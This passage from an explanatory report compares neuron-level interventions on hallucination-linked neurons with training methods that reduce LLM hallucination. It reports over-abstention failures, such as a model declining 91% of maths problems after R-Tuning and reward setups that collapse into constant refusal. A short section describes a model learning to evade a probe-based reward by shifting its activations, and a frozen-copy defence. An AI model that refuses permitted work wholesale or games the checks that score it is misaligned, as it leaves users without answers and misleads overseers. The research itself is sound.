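A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activations by the concept's direction and adding the results. If only B is present, this gives 1 for B and −0.5 for each of the others. A threshold at zero removes the negative values, leaving only the value for B. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

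Suppose the first neuron seems to stand for A, and an intervention sets it to zero. The reading for A drops from 1 to 0. B becomes (0, 0.87) and its reading drops to about 0.75, as does C's. The intervention therefore removes a quarter of the layer's signal for each of two unrelated concepts. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, each concept could lose much less of its signal, but many more concepts might be affected.

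A sparse autoencoder is meant to split a model's activations into separate features, so that an intervention can remove one and leave the others alone. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether this step is always necessary. They found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace causal pathways. If so, editing neurons may be nearly as precise as editing features. However, sparsity only means that few units matter for any given behaviour, and each of those units may still matter for other behaviours.

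### The claim that most neurons have one main job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that neurons are much easier to understand than the superposition account suggests. His central estimate, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

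Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" but also to scrambled web addresses and Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

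Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

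He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them, but he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error of about 4 points either way cannot explain the difference. Better tools may explain much of it, but so may a looser standard for what counts as an interpretation. The newsletter warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90%, since those figures also come from different models.

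Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes the standard. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, and he doubts that an explanation of a neuron can ever be known to be complete. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is more hopeful, but allows that Cammarata may be wrong about the neurons or about what follows from them. Cammarata describes his own essay as a working hypothesis, and a more detailed technical paper has yet to appear.

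The number of meanings a neuron has depends on how finely researchers divide them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to break down the text that activates a neuron into separate conditions, then groups similar ones. One neuron had two groups, one for causation in context and one for the use of prepositions. Cammarata would presumably look for a single idea that connects them. Both the two-group and single-idea descriptions could be accurate, and a researcher who wants to suppress only one of the two uses would still face the same problem.

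The distinction between a pole and a neuron matters for interventions because multiplying an activation by α changes both its positive and its negative values. Suppressing a neuron that has a different function on each side therefore affects both functions. CETT ignores sign, so the selection of H-neurons does not show which side predicts hallucination. For a neuron with two functions, an intervention could suppress the activation only when it has the sign associated with false answers.

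A network can also use a single concept for many purposes. The V-shape neuron may detect only one shape, but a network can use that shape to recognise cats, foxes, flames and cars, so deleting the neuron could affect recognition of all four. Similarly, a language neuron for unfamiliar names could influence refusals, spelling and the choice of a translation. Even if Cammarata is right, his finding would make side effects easier to predict but not less common.

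### Pushing neurons one at a time

A sweep of single-neuron interventions gives a rough idea of how often a small internal change has an unrelated effect. Researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons alone, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time, producing 884,736 replies.

In 34,220 replies (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies (4.0%) were off topic, and 8,827 (1.0%) still described an AI assistant, but one that scored high for weirdness. Together, these make up 8.8% of the replies, excluding milder changes and incoherent text. Since each neuron was tested in both directions, between 3.9% and 7.7% of the neurons produced at least one new identity.

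At the same rates, pushing each of 38 random neurons separately in one direction would noticeably change the reply in about three cases. Yet when Nguyen scaled random sets of 38 neurons together, answers on FaithEval hardly changed. The sweep may have used much stronger pushes, and questions about identity may be easier to disturb than multiple-choice questions about a passage. Because the rate of side effects depends on both the strength of the intervention and the question, 8.8% is not a general estimate for neuron suppression.

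The sweep also does not measure truthfulness or ability. A model may claim to be a sea captain and still name the capital of Ireland correctly, or describe itself accurately but get the capital wrong. The sweep does show that changes can occur that a hallucination test would miss. Researchers could use the same question to check an H-neuron intervention, scaling all the selected neurons together at the intended strength and using random neurons of similar CETT as a control.

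## Comparison with training a model to hallucinate less

The main alternative to scaling neurons is further training, which adjusts the model's weights so that it gives fewer false answers. Training has cut wrong answers far more than suppressing H-neurons has, but much of the reduction comes from teaching the model to decline to answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist because training and benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench,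 can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If p is the probability that the answer is correct and a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) k

Abstaining scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). For answering to score higher only above a confidence of t, the penalty k has to be t / (1 − t). The table shows the expected score for answering.

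| Chance of being correct | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state a confidence target in each question. One model could then do well at every target by answering only when it is confident enough. If the penalty is unstated, the best model depends on how much each user minds a wrong answer. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.

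The argument identifies an incentive but does not measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. Training the same model with and without credit for abstaining tests this more directly.

### Five ways to train the same model

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. They compared several methods, including these five:

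- Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the reference answers.
- R-Tuning first samples 256 replies to each training question. If none is correct, it replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" before fine-tuning.
- RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards replies that a model of human preferences scores highly.
- Reinforcement learning with a binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.
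- Reinforcement learning with a ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The table gives averages over the four question sets when the model had to answer from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
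| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 74% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

As Kalai and colleagues predict, the binary reward eliminated abstentions, and although it raised accuracy by 4.6 points, it raised wrong answers by 10.2. Plain fine-tuning did worse on both accuracy and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model to state things it has not learned.

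R-Tuning and the ternary reward produced nearly the same number of abstentions, but the share of correct answers was 11 percentage points higher with the ternary reward. After R-Tuning, the error rate on attempted questions was no lower than before training, so on average the model did no better than if it had withheld answers at random. R-Tuning was more selective with Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the error rate on attempted questions from 73% to 54%, but that model then answered only 21% of the questions.

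Abstention learned on factual questions can spread to other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83.0%. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. When trained with the ternary reward instead, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. A likely reason is that R-Tuning fixes the questions to decline before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring the model's current replies.

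Training with the ternary reward also improved the model's use of documents. When Wei and colleagues supplied retrieved text with each question, it raised average accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. It also ranked first on their main score, accuracy minus the hallucination rate, which is unsurprising because the reward optimises the same quantity. The separate accuracy and hallucination rates are better evidence, and they barely changed when three different language models judged the CRAG answers.

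### Preference training for factuality

RLHF did not reduce wrong answers in that comparison. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers the explanation that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, so preference training can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. However, Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in model output.

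One remedy is to choose the preferred replies by factual accuracy. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. They generated eight replies to each prompt, checked the claims in each against web pages, and paired the two replies with the largest difference in accuracy. They limited the difference in length between paired replies to 10%, because a model can otherwise make fewer errors by writing less.

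In long answers from Qwen3-8B, DPO reduced the share of false claims from 76.2% to 66.9%. Reinforcement learning reduced it to 51.7% with a similar accuracy score as the reward, and to 45.8% with a simpler reward. The simpler reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the reply and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives a starting rate of 61.9%, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the absolute rates.

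Chen, Asai and colleagues also let the model abstain on short questions. With the all-or-nothing reward, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% on average across PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The model kept its accuracy when prompted to make its best guess, which suggests it had learned when to withhold an answer and had not forgotten facts.

This reward treats an abstention as well as a correct answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. Taken alone, it would therefore favour abstaining on every uncertain question. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities:

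reward − β × distance from the original model

The model can drift towards always abstaining if β is too small, and training hardly changes it if β is too large. The balance between correct answers and abstentions therefore depends partly on β and on when training stops.

The all-or-nothing reward had milder side effects than the graded one. The score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the graded reward. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the procedure ruled out the worst losses.

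### How a penalty for errors changes training, and how it fails

The ternary reward corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. Changing the reward for abstaining to r moves this threshold to (1 + r) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG with retrieved documents. The accuracy figures are calculated from their published scores.

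| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results change in the direction the calculation predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. The next increase reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points.

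Training can still fail to reach the best policy. The algorithm used here, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and scores each reply relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group of eight replies contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training makes abstention more likely. Once all eight replies are abstentions, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question, even if it could have learned the right answer.

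*KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate early training, which can push a model into constant abstention before it has explored correct answers. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives such collapses mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. A scoring rule that suits the evaluation of finished models can work poorly as a training reward.

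*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded two small models for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. A reward of 0.3 cut wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B from 32.5% to 10.3%, and the model abstained on 41.0% of questions. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. The method did not reduce hallucination on open-ended questions, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

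Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid these failures. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies agents that search for information, which find it much easier to decline a question than to search for the answer. It first estimates how often the model can answer each question, then gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model can usually answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models with explicit confidence targets and reports that they largely keep their general abilities. Users could also adjust such a target, much like α, to make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

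### Rewards from internal probes

Checking every claim in a long answer against the web is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to replace most of this checking and tested the method on Gemma-3-12B.

One probe finds factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates the chance that each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it in a separate passage. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning trains the model to get higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes.

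The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 points came from successful retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from having those retractions and corrections in the answer, which led the model to write fewer false claims afterward. The result also depended on generating 32 possible retractions or corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. Running the trained weights without the probes would therefore lose most of the benefit.

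The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the 10-point reduction did not come from saying less. Most general abilities hardly changed. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 73.0%, but on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Prasad and colleagues describe the scores as similar, although a two-point drop on MMLU could matter in a model meant to be more factual.

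Computing rewards from probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. Neither figure includes the rest of the training.

Scaling H-neurons works only if the neurons that predict hallucination also influence it. A probe-based reward needs only a reliable prediction, because training can change any weights that improve the score. A signal that predicts hallucination without influencing it could therefore still be useful for training.

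Rewarding a model for scoring well on a probe can also teach it to evade the probe by changing its activations without changing its claims. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing different text. Checks by Gemini suggest that the text did become more accurate, although Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes.

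### H-neurons before and after instruction tuning

H-neurons already predict hallucination in base models. To test this, Gao and colleagues added "Answer:" to each question, cut the reply at the first line break, and applied the probes from the tuned models without refitting them. In the Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86.

An origin in pre-training fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who show that a model trained to match the distribution of its training text will make errors even if that text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. However, the theory does not cover particular neurons, so it does not confirm that H-neurons cause these errors.

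Instruction tuning also changes H-neurons less than most others. Gao and colleagues measured the change in each neuron's up-projection and down-projection weights as

drift = 1 − cosine similarity

Two vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. Gao and colleagues standardised the two drifts, averaged them and ranked all neurons, giving higher ranks to those that changed less. H-neurons had an average rank above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, compared with a typical rank of 0.5 for all neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that standard instruction tuning largely preserves the circuits behind hallucination.

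Training aimed at reducing hallucination could still work. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests and often rewards it for answering, so if H-neurons promote compliance, this training would probably do little to weaken them. A reward that penalises wrong answers could change them much more.

The measure of drift also ignores the length of a vector. If training shrank a column of the down-projection from (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4), it would suppress the neuron's output by 90%, but the cosine similarity would still be 1 and the drift 0. Scaling a neuron's activation by a fixed factor is equivalent to this kind of weight edit, so the measure would miss the change that suppression makes. It also leaves out the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active.

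Training could reduce hallucination without changing H-neurons, either by changing the attention heads and earlier layers that determine their inputs or by strengthening the features that lead to "I don't know". A direct test would apply the H-neuron probe to a model before and after training with the ternary reward, measure changes in length as well as direction, and check whether suppressing the neurons still affects compliance.

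### The same direction during and after training

Persona vectors allow a closer comparison of the two approaches. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found steering directions, rather than single neurons, for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers can subtract a trait's vector from a model's activations after training or apply it during fine-tuning, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

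The second method, preventative steering, adds the hallucination vector during training to reduce hallucination later. If the training data would push a model two units along this direction, the researchers can add those two units themselves, so the model can fit the data without changing its weights in that direction. Removing the vector after training then removes the unwanted shift.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They report that a follow-up by two of the original researchers recommends preventative steering because it preserves MMLU accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points as they increased the strength of preventative steering.

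However, preventative steering did little to prevent hallucination. Fine-tuning on data that encouraged the two traits raised their scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. Even at its greatest strength, preventative steering left hallucination scores of 77.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, 70.0% in Qwen2.5-14B and 94.6% in Llama. Subtracting the vector during generation brought the scores below 6%, but in Llama the coherence score for the hallucination test dropped to 40%.

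Tang and colleagues applied subtraction to the original models, which had not been trained on the harmful data, so these results do not show that subtraction works better. They also measured MMLU only for preventative steering, so their results cannot show which method preserves more knowledge. A fair test would use both methods to counter the effects of the same harmful data and compare MMLU scores at the same level of hallucination.

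Other steering experiments partly fill this gap. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models during generation to follow supplied text more closely. Most methods caused only small losses on the general benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K, but all of them significantly reduced accuracy when the text contained distracting information.

Preventative steering also had an unexpected effect on safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than the one in hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Gao and colleagues propose a similar link between hallucination and harmful compliance for H-neurons, but each result comes from a single training run.

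### Training only the selected neurons

A hybrid method could train only the weights of the H-neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, each neuron has 2,560 weights in each of the three feed-forward matrices. Training 38 neurons would adjust 291,840 weights, or about 0.007% of the model.

Scaling a neuron changes only how strongly it writes to the residual stream, while training could also change what activates it and the direction in which it writes. A neuron that promotes answering whenever a question names a familiar person could, in principle, be trained to activate only when the model also has the requested fact.

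Gao and colleagues suggest targeted neuron editing as a future direction but do not test it. Such an experiment would need a control that trains an equal number of random neurons. Wang and Veitch found that random attention heads often worked as well as selected ones once they had optimised the edit. The same could happen with neurons, in which case the benefit would come from the training rather than from the choice of neurons. Near-duplicates of the trained neurons could also limit the gain, since any left frozen would continue to act as before.

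### Costs, control and persistence

| | Scaling selected neurons | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled replies for selecting neurons and choosing α | Labelled examples, or a way to score new replies throughout training |
| Computing | Low; almost no extra cost per reply for fixed scaling | High during training; usually none per reply afterwards |
| Reversing it | Set α back to 1 | Reload the old weights |
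| Access | Weights or internal activations | Weights and enough memory to update them |
| Persistence | Lasts if saved in the weights | Lasts, but further training can weaken it |
| Side effects | Few tests beyond short answers | More tests, with results that vary widely by method |

Training a model to hallucinate less can take much more computation than intervening on its neurons. Gao and colleagues selected H-neurons using 2,000 labelled replies, though they had to sample each question ten times to find suitable ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues needed a 32-billion-parameter verifier to check replies throughout training, and ran four copies of it on a cluster of eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The gap is smaller for adaptive interventions, which need more computation. Zhang and colleagues present LLM-CAS as a way to avoid resource-intensive fine-tuning, but it trains a separate agent and adds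 computation to each reply.

Scaling is easier to adjust than training. An operator can use one α for medical questions and another for fiction, whereas a model trained with a fixed penalty has one level of caution built in. Training with explicit confidence targets could remove much of this advantage. A user who can reach a model only through a company's website cannot use either method, although some companies let customers fine-tune a model without releasing its weights.

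Neither method's effect is necessarily permanent. Tang and colleagues' experiments with harmful fine-tuning show that further training can easily bring back hallucination. Since H-neurons change little in ordinary tuning, the same set of neurons might remain useful after an update, but nobody has shown that suppressing them would still have the same effect.

Published research by developers also focuses more on training and evaluation than on suppressing neurons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, and most of the TruthRL team works at Meta. Both papers propose changes to scoring or rewards, and neither reports neuron-level intervention in a commercial model. However, these research papers do not show which methods the companies use in their products.

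### No head-to-head trial

None of these studies compares H-neuron suppression with truthfulness training on the same model, questions and scoring rule. The nearest comparison involves Llama-3.1-8B. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tested suppression on this model and two others, and the average hallucination rate rose by 0.19 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the ternary reward lowered its rate by 32.6 points. However, the questions differed, and five of the six suppression tasks asked the model to choose from fixed options.

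A different scoring rule could also reverse the conclusion. The ternary reward lowered accuracy by 1.1 points when the model answered from memory, because nearly all the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. If refusals counted as wrong, as they did for Cavus and colleagues, this training would look like a slight failure, as H-neuron suppression did.

A fair trial would let every version of the model abstain and compare accuracy at the same abstention rate. It would also include a version that is only instructed to say "I don't know" when unsure, since a prompt takes fewer resources than either intervention. Testing suppression on the trained model would show whether the two methods complement each other or remove the same errors.
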